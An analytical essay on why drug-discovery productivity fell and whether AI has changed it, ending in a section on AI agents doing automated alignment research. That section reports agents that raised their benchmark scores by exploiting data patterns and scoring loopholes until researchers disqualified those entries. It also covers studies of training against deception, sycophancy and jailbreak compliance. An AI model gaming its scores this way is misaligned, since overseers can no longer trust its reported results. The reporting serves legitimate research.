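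According to *The Role of the Insulin/IGF System in Cancer*, some specialists still defend the target, blaming trials that combined the wrong drugs or failed to pick out the patients most likely to respond. But Jentzsch and colleagues cite a review suggesting that most of the trials did use biological markers. One of the drugs also failed in colon cancer even though researchers had identified possible markers for it there. The drugs may have done so little because tumour cells can often switch to another growth signal when a drug blocks the first.

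One of the 16 drugs succeeded, though not against cancer. Roche had tested the antibody teprotumumab in about 525 cancer patients. Another company, Horizon, later developed it for thyroid eye disease, a swelling of the tissue behind the eyes that is linked to Graves' disease, and the FDA approved it in 2020. The drug's chemistry was good enough and its target was useful, but Roche had tested it against the wrong disease.

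## What happened when drug companies changed how they chose?

The clearest example is AstraZeneca. After it stopped rewarding scientists for the number of compounds they put into development, the share of its drug candidates that made it through Phase 3 rose from 4 to 19 percent. Better choices probably explain part of that rise, but the company also cut back on near-identical compounds, which would have raised the percentage anyway. Across the industry, the number of new drugs per dollar spent had stopped falling at about the same time, apparently because companies moved towards diseases for which promising drug candidates are easier to identify.

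### Why companies rewarded volume

Managers can easily report counts of compounds, and company scientists fear losing a programme if they admit that its disease model is poor. Academic scientists have little reason to expose bad models either. Scannell told Lubroth that, on the most cynical view, an exciting false positive helps a career more than a dull true negative.

Companies often don't write down why they trust a model. Scannell and colleagues cite a review of 28 investigator brochures, which describe a compound to the doctors who will test it in people. Fewer than a third gave any reason for the choice of animal model, and none discussed alternatives.

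Patents also favour volume. A company can patent a new compound with little evidence that it helps anyone, but it can't easily stop rivals from using the knowledge that a target matters. Cancer researchers told Scannell they knew their models were poor, but if they paid for better ones, competitors would learn the target from the first patient results and could make their own drugs against it without paying for the model.

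Selling a drug can bring in far more money than developing the tests used to find it, as happened with hepatitis C. Gilead's drug sofosbuvir was so profitable that it caused a political controversy, but few politicians have heard of replicons, the lab models that made such drugs possible. Scannell notes that about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials in 2018, chosen with models that nearly everyone involved thought inadequate. Trying more compounds can be sensible for a single company even when the industry as a whole would do better with better tests.

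### AstraZeneca's review of its failures

AstraZeneca spent $38.2 billion on research over about ten years and launched four drugs, according to an analysis reported by BioPharma Dive in 2014. Mene Pangalos, who joined from Pfizer in 2010 to run early research, said in pharmaphorum's *AstraZeneca now led by science, not commercial milestones, says R&D head* that the company was among the leaders in putting drug candidates into human trials but among the worst at launching them. In BiotechDispatch's *'Growing' the company rather than 'protecting' it*, he said that other companies had also pursued quantity, but that AstraZeneca may have been late to stop.

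AstraZeneca's scientists reviewed the company's small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010. They finished in 2011 but did not publish the results until May 2014, while AstraZeneca was fighting off a takeover by Pfizer. *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (Krol, 2014) summarises their finding that managers had judged teams by how many compounds they had in active testing, so teams advanced anything that met a minimal standard of evidence. An exceptional number of compounds passed Phase 1, and then a disproportionate number failed in Phase 2. Phase 1 mostly tests safety, so a compound that has no effect has a good chance of passing.

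In 40 percent of the projects that ended because the drug didn't work, the team said it had lacked either clear evidence linking the target to the disease or a well-validated animal model. Projects with better evidence failed less often. Only 27 percent had failed in Phase 2 when the target had a known genetic link to the disease in people. In Phase 2b, the later part of that phase, only 18 percent had failed when the team started with a biomarker, a measurable sign that the drug was working. Some of this may be hindsight, because a team whose drug has failed can easily remember having had doubts.

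The review also criticised the company's choice of back-up compounds, kept in case the leading compound failed. Many were minor variants of the leading compound, with no reason to expect them to do better. One project had seven back-ups, and all failed because of the same toxicity finding. As with the 16 IGF-1R drugs, the failures weren't independent, so seven back-ups made the company's pipeline look much bigger but gave little more protection than one.

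### The five Rs

In 2011 AstraZeneca began to judge projects by its 5R framework. The names are the company's, and the right-hand column explains roughly what each one requires of a team.

| | What the team needs to show |
|---|---|
| Right target | Acting on the target is likely to change the disease in people |
| Right tissue | Enough of the drug reaches the part of the body where it has to act |
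| Right safety | The dose that helps is well below the dose that harms |
| Right patient | Doctors can identify the people most likely to benefit |
| Right commercial potential | The drug would improve enough on existing treatments for someone to pay for it |

Pangalos described the change as a shift from "milestone seeking" to "truth seeking". Managers started asking scientists whether they truly believed a compound would become a medicine that met an unmet need. They also expected teams to explain why the drug should affect the disease, according to Krol, and encouraged them to look for biomarkers and for groups of patients likely to respond.

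The cancer drug olaparib shows why choosing the right patients matters. AstraZeneca had written it off, but its scientists insisted on another look and found that it could help ovarian cancer patients with a mutation in a BRCA gene. The FDA approved it for such patients in 2014. The case also shows the risk of dropping weak projects quickly, since a stricter company might never have gone back to olaparib.

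### How much did the framework help?

BioCentury's *AstraZeneca says 5R framework increased productivity* (2018) reports that 4 percent of the company's drug candidates made it from nomination to the end of Phase 3 in 2005–2010, compared with 19 percent in 2012–2016. AstraZeneca employees and shareholders reported these figures, and they had no control group, so nobody knows what would have happened without the framework.

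Other companies make a rough comparison group. According to Endpoints News' *AstraZeneca's outgoing R&D chief Mene Pangalos reflects on a 14-year R&D turnaround*, the industry average fell from 6 to 4 percent while AstraZeneca's rate rose, so a general improvement in drug research can't explain the rise. But the other companies were working on a different mix of diseases and drugs, and not all of them had just had a terrible few years, as AstraZeneca had.

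A company that overhauls its research after a bad run will tend to improve anyway, because some of the bad run was bad luck. But that should only have returned AstraZeneca's success rate to around the industry average of 6 percent, and it reached 19 percent. The changes seen by 2014 are harder to interpret. Success rates had risen in Phase 2 and fallen in Phase 1, as they should if teams had become more willing to stop weak projects early. But AstraZeneca's Phase 1 rate had been unusually high and its Phase 2 rate unusually low, so a return to normal could also explain both changes.

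The smaller portfolio matters more. PharmaTimes' *What goes up…* (2018) points out that the number of compounds under investigation dropped sharply while the number entering Phase 3 stayed the same. If a company cuts its candidates from 100 to 21 and four still succeed, its success rate rises from 4 to 19 percent, though it produces no more drugs. The company does save the cost of 79 failures, which is a real gain if those candidates would have gone far enough to be expensive.

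Some of that saving did not require a better understanding of disease. Pangalos told pharmaphorum that around half of the compounds in the old clinical pipeline were back-ups. If half of the nominated candidates were also back-ups, and none of those back-ups succeeded, dropping them would have doubled the success rate from 4 to 8 percent. Better choices, luck and other changes would then account for the remaining rise of about 2.4-fold.

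AstraZeneca also narrowed its research to areas where its new chief executive, Pascal Soriot, thought it could compete. Moving out of difficult diseases raises a company's success rate even if its scientists judge each project as before. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) adds that the data cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, so they are a weak test of whether the framework helps with new biology.

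Few candidates nominated after 2011 could have finished Phase 3 by 2016, so the 19 percent presumably combines success rates from separate stages. Many of the drugs that succeeded in Phase 3 in those years must have been ones AstraZeneca chose under the old system. The framework could have helped managers decide which of them to continue, but it can't have contributed to their discovery.

The framework probably did improve AstraZeneca's decisions, but by much less than the fivefold rise suggests. It may also have made lucky discoveries like Viagra less likely, because a company that tests fewer compounds, each for a reason stated in advance, has fewer chances to make them. According to a 2012 paper cited by PharmaTimes, 24 percent of marketed drugs and 35 percent of cancer drugs came wholly or partly from serendipity.

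### Why did the industry's decline stop?

Ringel and colleagues gave the most detailed account of the change around 2010 in a 2020 paper. As Scannell and colleagues summarise it, genetics helped companies match targets and laboratory models to the right patients, companies moved towards rare diseases with simple genetic causes, and managers became more willing to stop projects that weren't working. AstraZeneca tried to make the last of these changes.

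AstraZeneca's reforms came too late to end the decline, since drugs approved around 2010 were mostly chosen around 2000. Genetic studies of common diseases also came too late. The genetics of rare diseases fits the dates better because researchers had already found the faulty genes behind many of them. If a single gene causes a disease, scientists can often create the same fault in an animal or a cell and get a fairly good model of the disease. *Future prospects for human genetics and genomics in drug discovery* credits the recovery increasingly to genetics, first in rare diseases and cancer and only recently in common diseases.

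Drugs for rare diseases made up 39 percent of FDA approvals in 2017, according to PharmaTimes, and 60 percent in 2020, according to *2020 in review* (2021). Companies also had commercial reasons for this shift, including tax breaks, longer market exclusivity, high prices and less competition. So the shift doesn't show that they had become better judges of science, although choosing a problem that good tests can solve is a form of good judgement.

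Regulators may have contributed by becoming more flexible. In 2012 the FDA introduced the "breakthrough therapy" designation, which gives companies extra help with drugs that look much better than existing treatments. BCG's *Unlocking Productivity in Biopharmaceutical R&D* counts ten such drugs among the 53 approved in 2014, including the five with the highest expected sales, but says the effect might be a one-time acceleration. Faster reviews bring approvals forward without creating more drugs. Accepting smaller trials or earlier signs of benefit could lower costs permanently, but the breakthrough designation came two years after the decline had stopped.

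*The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) examined the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 trials from 2012 to 2023, and found that late-stage failure rates were still high. This suggests that companies across the industry had not become much better at choosing. Financial returns have recovered somewhat, largely because of GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity. Deloitte puts the 2025 return on research at 7.0 percent, or 2.9 percent without those drugs.

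The move to rare diseases also changes what the flat trend means for patients:

eligible patients per dollar = drugs per dollar × eligible patients per drug

After 2010, drugs per dollar stayed roughly flat and each drug had fewer eligible patients, so productivity measured in eligible patients per dollar kept declining. That is a reason not to treat the end of Eroom's law as a general recovery.

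In *What does it take to make progress in a disease?*, Ringel, Dethier and colleagues compared diseases that have a successful therapy with diseases that don't. They found that success typically required five things: an understanding of what drives the disease, a way to change that biology, a laboratory model that predicts results in people, a way to identify the right patients, and a way to measure whether they improve. The list is close to AstraZeneca's, and this study at least had a comparison group. However, researchers learn a lot about a disease from a successful drug, so some of the five may have followed the first good therapy rather than led to it.

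### What is a better test worth?

Companies may also underinvest in better tests because their financial models give such tests no value. They usually value a drug project by its risk-adjusted net present value (rNPV), which for *n* stages is

rNPV = *r* × *p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ − (*c*₁ + *c*₂*p*₁ + … + *c*ₙ*p*₁…*p*ₙ₋₁)

Here *r* is the reward if regulators approve the drug, *c* is the cost of each stage, and *p* is the chance of passing it. Mellnik and Scannell object that *p* lumps together good drugs that pass and bad drugs that pass. They therefore split it, as Scannell explained to Lubroth:

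chance of passing = (share of good drugs × true positive rate) + (share of bad drugs × false positive rate)

A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose 20 percent of the drugs entering Phase 2 are good, and a good drug is worth $1 billion. A Phase 3 trial costs $200 million and identifies good drugs perfectly. The two possible Phase 2 trials cost the same.

| | Ordinary trial | Better trial |
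|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 50% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 37.5% | 27.5% |
| Drugs that pass | 40% | 40% |
| Share of passing drugs that are good | 25% | 45% |
| Value per drug entering Phase 2, before the cost of Phase 2 | $20 million | $100 million |

If the company uses the same historical Phase 3 success rate in the rNPV formula for both trials, it gets the same answer, even though the better trial is worth $80 million more per drug. An analyst could raise the Phase 3 success rate for drugs that passed the better trial, but the standard method gives no guide to how much.

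Mellnik and Scannell's full model links four stages. They chose the correlations and other settings to roughly match historical pass rates. A drug counts as good if it earns more than alternative investments would. About 5 percent of the starting candidates are good.

| Stage | Predictive validity | Share that pass | Share of survivors that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 0.50 | 69% | 6% |
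| Phase 1 | 0.60 | 54% | 11% |
| Phase 2 | 0.65 | 34% | 24% |
| Phase 3 and approval | 0.80 | 61% | 38% |

Even after approval, most drugs in the model are not good investments. If every test had a predictive validity of zero, the same share of candidates would pass each stage, but those that passed would be no better than the original pool. To value a new test, the company works out how much the test raises the final share of good drugs. If that share rises from 3 to 4 percent and a good drug is worth $100, the test is worth $1 per drug. The same test is worth more in a large market because a good drug is worth more there.

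The answer depends on correlations that companies can rarely measure, so it may look more precise than it is. Scannell has used this approach in consulting work for Emulate, which makes organ chips, to estimate the value of better tests for liver damage. He has also used it to help companies argue with investors who judge them by historical success rates. He told Lubroth that in those arguments it can show the direction of an error even when nobody can calculate its size.

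Better accounting also can't stop rivals from copying a target. Scannell and colleagues therefore suggest that companies that together have a large share of the drugs in one field should jointly pay for better tests, if competition law allows it.

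## Has AI changed the output of drug discovery?

AI has not yet measurably changed how many new drugs companies get for their research money. It has sped up the design of compounds, and drugs discovered with its help seem to pass Phase 1 more often than other drugs. But in Phase 2, where companies usually first learn whether a drug helps patients, the few AI-discovered drugs with results have succeeded about as often as other drugs. Most AI-discovered drugs are still in trials, so it is too early to judge AI by approvals.

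### What AI speeds up

Drug companies mainly use AI for early steps such as proposing targets, predicting protein shapes and designing molecules. To propose a target, software might compare gene activity in healthy and diseased tissue and rank the proteins that seem to drive the difference. Programs such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold estimate a protein's shape from its sequence, which can save months of laboratory work. A generative model can then design molecules that should fit that shape.

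The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine designed the lung drug rentosertib in roughly this way. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, its software generated molecules that could form hydrogen bonds with a particular amino acid in the target protein. The design also included a water-repelling group to fill a deep pocket nearby. Insilico's scientists report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that the company took about 18 months to go from discovering the target to nominating a compound for development. The review *AI in Drug Discovery* gives three to six years for conventional projects, though that includes the further work needed to reach Phase 1.

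Companies had already sped up these same steps with combinatorial chemistry, mass screening and genomics. In his OECD essay, Scannell wrote that many methods now called AI have been used in drug research for decades, and that productivity fell while companies were using them. He expected AI to help, especially with chemistry, but wrote that it had rarely made progress on the steps that limit the rate of drug discovery.

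Those steps mostly involve experiments on living things. The review *Computer-aided drug discovery* points out that AI-assisted compounds still needed extensive chemistry, pharmacology and laboratory testing to reach human trials. Researchers then have to recruit patients for the trials. If a drug is meant to slow a disease over a year, each patient needs about a year of follow-up, however quickly a computer designed the compound.

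The savings from faster laboratory work are also limited. In the cost study by DiMasi and colleagues, work before human trials made up about 43 percent of the cost of an approved drug, including failures and the cost of capital. If AI made all of that work free but the compounds were no better, the cost per drug would fall by slightly less than half.

### How AI-discovered drugs do in trials

The most widely cited figures come from Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* They reviewed the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the counts behind their success rates. In Phase 1, 21 of 24 compounds succeeded (about 87 percent), and in Phase 2, four of ten did.

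ProMarket puts the historical success rate at about 50 percent for Phase 1 and around 40 percent for Phase 2. If each compound had a 50 percent chance of passing Phase 1, the probability of at least 21 out of 24 passing would be about 1 in 7,000, so luck is a poor explanation for the Phase 1 result.

There are other explanations, though. Jayatunga and colleagues included existing drugs that AI had matched to a new disease, and doctors may already have known some of these were safe. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* warns that companies use the label "AI-discovered" very loosely and that many of the results come from their own announcements. A young company with only one or two drugs has strong reasons to announce a success and continue development. AstraZeneca also had an exceptional Phase 1 record in the years when too many of its drugs were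 failing in Phase 2.

The Phase 2 result is much weaker evidence. With four successes out of ten, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 74 percent. The sample is too small to rule out that AI nearly doubled the usual success rate, or that it cut the rate by more than half.

The industry average may also be the wrong comparison, because around half of the trials of AI-discovered drugs were in cancer. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 21 percent of cancer drugs passed Phase 2 between 2017 and 2025. If half of the ten drugs were for cancer, we would expect roughly 30 percent to pass. Four of the ten passed, which is a little better, but ten drugs with a true success rate of 30 percent would do at least this well about a third of the time.

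There doesn't seem to be a newer count of comparable scope. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, still calls the 2024 analysis the most informative of its kind. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, rates even the early results less favorably and concludes that AI-discovered compounds progress through trials at about the same rate as others. Its examples include DSP-1181, an AI-designed compound that its developers dropped after Phase 1 even though it had looked safe.

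### Why the two phases might give different results

Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule. Researchers measure how well the body absorbs it, how long it stays there and which doses cause harm. These properties depend largely on chemical structure, and companies can train models on decades of measurements from many thousands of compounds.

Phase 2 depends much more on the choice of target. Even a flawless compound fails if its target has little to do with the disease. AI models have far fewer examples to learn from when choosing targets. Minikel and colleagues counted only 450 human targets of drugs that had ever reached the market, and for most diseases only a handful are relevant.

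*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* uses this distinction to explain the 2024 figures, arguing that AI is good at producing well-behaved molecules but does not yet make the choice of target much less risky. That seems plausible, though the distinction isn't clear-cut. Blocking the right protein can cause harm that appears in Phase 1, and a drug against an excellent target can fail in Phase 2 because too little of the drug reaches the diseased tissue.

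### A target that AI helped choose

Rentosertib is the best current test of whether AI can pick a new drug target. Insilico is developing it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. According to *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026), the company's software combined several kinds of molecular data from scarred tissue with a score for each protein's relevance to ageing, and ranked a protein called TNIK highly. None of the three approved drugs for the disease acts on TNIK.

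In the Phase 2a trial, researchers in China randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, alongside their usual medicines. The main aim was to check safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*.

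This trial did not settle whether AI can identify a target and design a molecule for it, although McTiernan writes that it did. Each group had only about 18 patients. If individual changes in lung capacity had a standard deviation of 200 millilitres (an assumed figure), the difference between two groups of 18 would have a standard error of about 67 millilitres. The observed difference of 119 millilitres would then be less than two standard errors from zero. The 60-milligram group was also one of three that could have produced a good result by chance.

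The Phase 3 trial should be much more informative. It will enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China, treat them for 52 weeks, and compare how fast their lung capacity declines. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had dosed the first patient, 15 months after the Phase 2a results appeared in a journal. Results are unlikely before 2028.

### A target that others had already proved

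Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, had an easier start because its target was already established. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that relays immune signals, as does deucravacitinib, which Bristol Myers Squibb has sold since 2022. The biotechnology company Nimbus designed zasocitinib with the software firm Schrödinger, relying heavily on physics-based simulations as well as machine learning, so some people wouldn't call it an AI drug.

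Takeda compared the two drugs directly in a Phase 3 trial. After 16 weeks, 36.5 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9 percent on deucravacitinib. In *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (2026), the trial's principal investigator, Stein Gold, attributes the gap to how selectively zasocitinib blocks TYK2 and how long it suppresses the immune signal IL-23. The FDA has begun a priority review and should decide by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

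Better chemistry produced a large benefit here. Both drugs had the same target, but one cleared patients' skin about 2.6 times as often. So faster and more accurate design can help patients once someone has shown which target works. But the trial provides very little evidence on whether computers can find the next target. A better drug of a known type also adds only one approval to the industry's total, the same as a worse one.

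### A programme that failed

Recursion, a company in Utah, used software to compare images of healthy cells with images of cells in which a disease gene had been switched off, and then looked for compounds that made the diseased cells look healthy again. One of these, an existing compound that Recursion named REC-994, became a candidate treatment for cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which clusters of leaky blood vessels form in the brain.

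Recursion tested REC-994 in a placebo-controlled Phase 2 trial with 62 patients. The drug appeared safe, and brain scans after a year suggested that the higher dose might shrink the lesions. Longer follow-up did not confirm this, and the company dropped the drug in 2025. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists limited efficacy as the problem and says the result contributed to a restructuring of Recursion's pipeline.

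REC-994 passed a fast, automated test on cells but then didn't help patients enough, like many products of high-throughput screening. One failure proves little, since most conventional drugs fail too. The same review describes a different kind of failure at Exscientia, another AI company, which stopped a programme against the A2A receptor after a competitor's data suggested limited effectiveness. Exscientia's molecule, however well designed, depended on the same target as its competitor's.

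### Wrong answers per second

Scannell thinks some AI companies are repeating the industry's old mistake. He told Lubroth that feeding AI data from poor biological models just increases the number of "wrong answers you can generate per second". He said some companies seem to choose a biological model because it is easy to automate, whether or not it predicts what happens in patients. At best, they test more virtual compounds against a good simulation of irrelevant cells.

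In *The predictive validity crisis*, Scannell and Singh (2025) make the same criticism of some early AI-first companies and contrast their approach with how antidepressants were discovered. Researchers found every major class of antidepressant by giving compounds to people and observing the effects. A company that trains AI on today's laboratory models of depression would be relying on tests that have never identified a new class without prior knowledge of how similar compounds affected people.

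But Scannell also values volume. He told Lubroth that "the best thing is quality plus quantity", and that he is enthusiastic about companies that first work hard on a realistic test and then use AI to get more out of it. His examples include Noetik, which applies AI to human tissue samples. He advises three of the companies he praised, so his list isn't neutral. Still, his position follows from his model, in which extra volume helps mainly when the test is good.

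Andreas Bender and Isidro Cortés-Ciriano reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2021). They compared the effects of making each stage of drug development faster, cheaper or more successful, and argued that better decisions about which compounds to take forward matter more than speed or cost. They also doubted that the available data were good enough for AI to make those decisions. Scannell writes in his essay that the data for many diseases that still lack good treatments are "lousy" by AI standards.

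A simplified calculation, which is not from their paper, shows why success rates matter so much:

cost per approval = (*L* + *c*₁)/(*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃) + *c*₂/(*p*₂*p*₃) + *c*₃/*p*₃

Here *L* is the cost of laboratory work per candidate, *c* is the cost of each trial phase, and *p* is the chance of passing it. The example uses $12 million for laboratory work and $8 million, $20 million and $90 million for the three phases. These are round numbers based on US government estimates quoted in The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, except for the split between Phases 1 and 2, which is a guess. The starting success rates are 50, 40 and 60 percent.

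| Change | Cost per approval | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | $400 million | |
| Laboratory work costs half as much | $350 million | 12% |
| Phase 1 success rises to 87% | $329 million | 18% |
| Phase 2 success rises to 70% | $293 million | 27% |
| Phase 2 success rises to 70% and Phase 3 to 80% | $220 million | 45% |

Raising Phase 1 success to 87 percent would increase the number of approvals per drug entering trials by about 74 percent, if the extra drugs did as well as the others in later phases. Costs would fall by less than this suggests, because the company would still pay for the same expensive failures in Phases 2 and 3. The same proportional improvement in Phase 2 would save 50 percent more. None of these changes would halve costs, although the calculation understates the value of faster discovery because it ignores the cost of time and of laboratory projects that never reach human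 trials.

### The optimists' case

The Century of Biology, a newsletter by a biotechnology investor, accepts that trials are the main reason drugs have become so expensive. It argues that discovery still matters because small companies do most of it and usually sell their drugs before Phase 3. Laboratory work accounts for about 7 percent of the direct cost of a new drug, but about 30 percent of spending through Phase 2. Better discovery could therefore make small companies much more productive long before it affects the industry's total costs.

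The newsletter also points out that earlier technologies, such as human genetics and biologics, have improved success rates. Biologics succeed about twice as often as small molecules. AI might have an effect of similar size, particularly where companies use it to analyse human data. The author suggests that if trials also became much cheaper, the industry might go from about 50 new drugs a year to 500.

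Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, told Drug Discovery News that rentosertib demonstrates AI's potential to shorten timelines, discover new targets and produce compounds with real clinical benefits. The evidence for shorter timelines is good, but the other two claims depend on the Phase 3 trial.

The optimists are right that earlier improvements in choosing targets raised success rates, so AI could in principle do the same. But genetics helped because it provided new evidence about people. An AI model trained on the old cell and animal data may find patterns that researchers missed, but it can't recover information about patients that the experiments never captured. Companies that collect better data probably have the best chance, and both Scannell and his critics seem to agree on this.

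Someone would also have to pay for trials of any additional good candidates. Ben Liu, who runs the drug developer Formation Bio, recalls offering a promising compound to a large company and hearing that the company already had "more good drugs discovered than we can afford to prosecute". Scannell suggests that if AI makes discovery cheap, whoever controls the remaining bottlenecks may make even more money, though he says it isn't obvious to him where the money will go.

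He also borrows a comparison from the physician and writer David Shaywitz. When American factories first adopted electricity, many replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the same belts and shafts. Productivity rose sharply only after owners rebuilt their factories around smaller motors at each workstation, which took another 20 or 30 years. Benefiting fully from AI may likewise require organising drug research differently, and nobody yet knows how.

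## Do AI agents in alignment research show the same pattern?

AI agents in alignment research show part of the same pattern. Automated alignment researchers, meaning agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments with little human help, have beaten people at raising scores on tests that people chose. When the agents had only one test to improve on, their best methods did little to raise scores on similar tests. Nobody has yet shown that agents can choose worthwhile alignment problems, and they have mostly done poorly in the few studies of their research judgment.

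The comparison with drug discovery relies on the following mapping between parts of the two fields. The mapping is an inference and doesn't come from the alignment studies.

| Drug discovery | Alignment research |
|---|---|
| Compound | A research idea, such as a new way to train a model |
| Screen | A benchmark, which is a standard test that gives a model a score |
| Target | The safety problem that researchers choose to work on |
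| Effect in patients | The behaviour of models that people actually use |

A benchmark's predictive validity is how closely its ranking of ideas matches how they would rank by performance in deployed models. Nobody has measured this for alignment benchmarks, and drug companies rarely measure it for their screens. If alignment research followed the drug industry's pattern, agents would test far more ideas and reach much higher scores, but deployed models would improve only slightly.

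In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) makes a related distinction, separating designing and running experiments from working out what to aim for and how to measure it. The best-known studies of agents are almost entirely about running experiments.

### Nine agents and one score

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of AI agents working on "weak-to-strong supervision". This is a small version of a problem people may one day face, supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model labels the training examples for a stronger one. Many of the labels are wrong, so the strong model may learn the weak model's mistakes. Researchers try to make the strong model perform as well as if all the labels had been correct.

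Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (strong model's result − weak model's result) / (result with correct labels − weak model's result)

Suppose the weak model is right 60 percent of the time, and the strong model would be right 80 percent of the time if trained on correct labels. If a training method gets the strong model to 70 percent, its PGR is 0.5.

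The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days. They shared their findings and code and worked for 800 hours in total, which cost about $18,000, or roughly $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison somewhat favored the agents, because they could invent new methods while the researchers only tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked, so 0.97 is the best of many results on the same test questions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new data.

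Two methods from the chat task had mixed results when applied to judging whether answers to mathematics and coding problems were correct. Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still about twice the score of the human-tuned methods. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at coding.

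Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The model's score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's announcement describes the method as the agents' most effective, but the technical post calls it one of the top performers and lists its PGR on the chat task as 0.78. Wen and colleagues suspect the problem was how they applied the method, because they tried only one simple way of extracting the model's preferences. This trial is the study's only evidence about a commercial model, and one trial of one method isn't enough to estimate how often the agents' ideas would transfer.

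The agents also raised their scores without solving the problem, mostly by exploiting patterns in the data or loopholes in the scoring. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified these entries, though none of them had predicted the shortcuts. Some of the shortcuts also worked on the separate, harder questions meant to test whether a method generalised, presumably because both sets contained the same patterns. Overlapping binding tests in drug discovery have the same weakness.

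### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, a second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tested agents on a wider range of problems. It had agents work on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to help with something harmful). An earlier version of the paper had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

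For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes, and saw the scores before proposing another. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and for each benchmark the researchers calculated

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

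They then combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root. A method that closes 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, so the agents had to improve on all of them.

The agents raised this score for all ten failures. For each failure, their top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. If the methods had made no difference, ten wins out of ten would happen by luck about once in 1,000 tries. The gains held when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The methods also beat the untrained model in almost all the audits, in which an AI auditor invents new scenarios, talks to the model being tested for up to five turns, and has a judge rate the tested model's worst behaviour.

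These audits are a more realistic test than a fixed list of questions, but they aren't fully independent because the auditor and the judge were both Claude models, like the agents. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that agents with shared training may also share errors.

The methods also had a side effect. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The researchers' check on general abilities missed this because it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, but it is hard to attribute drops in all ten to chance.

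Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The researchers had up to eight hours to write down each idea and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. For each of the seven, the best agent method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For three of them, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

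The result is weaker evidence about people than it seems, because the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. Few methods in any field work on the first attempt. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and differed only by random noise, the highest score would be about 2.65 standard deviations above the average. With four methods, about the number of human ideas per failure, it would be about 1.03. The results on unseen benchmarks avoid this bias, but they compare the agents' methods with untrained models, not with the human ideas.

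Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help. Thirty runs that began with one did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own starting point. In a separate experiment on jailbreaks, giving each of five agents a different human idea made the search more varied at first, but the agents converged on similar methods after about 20 attempts. Chen and colleagues point out that this doesn't show human ideas are useless, because all the agents had read a survey of human research before they started.

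In the April study, by contrast, the starting points mattered a lot. The researchers gave each of the nine agents that reached 0.97 a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as trying interpretability tools. Agents without such suggestions quickly settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score, rather than more than four times. The literature survey may have replaced this guidance in the August study, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

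In the test closest to real use, Chen and colleagues asked an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 to write training data for an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. The agent tried more than 50 data sets in about 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, raised the early version's audit score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. This result is more promising than the Claude Sonnet 4 trial, but the agent was optimising its score on the same kind of audit, and the study did not measure how the model behaved with real users.

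### One benchmark was not enough

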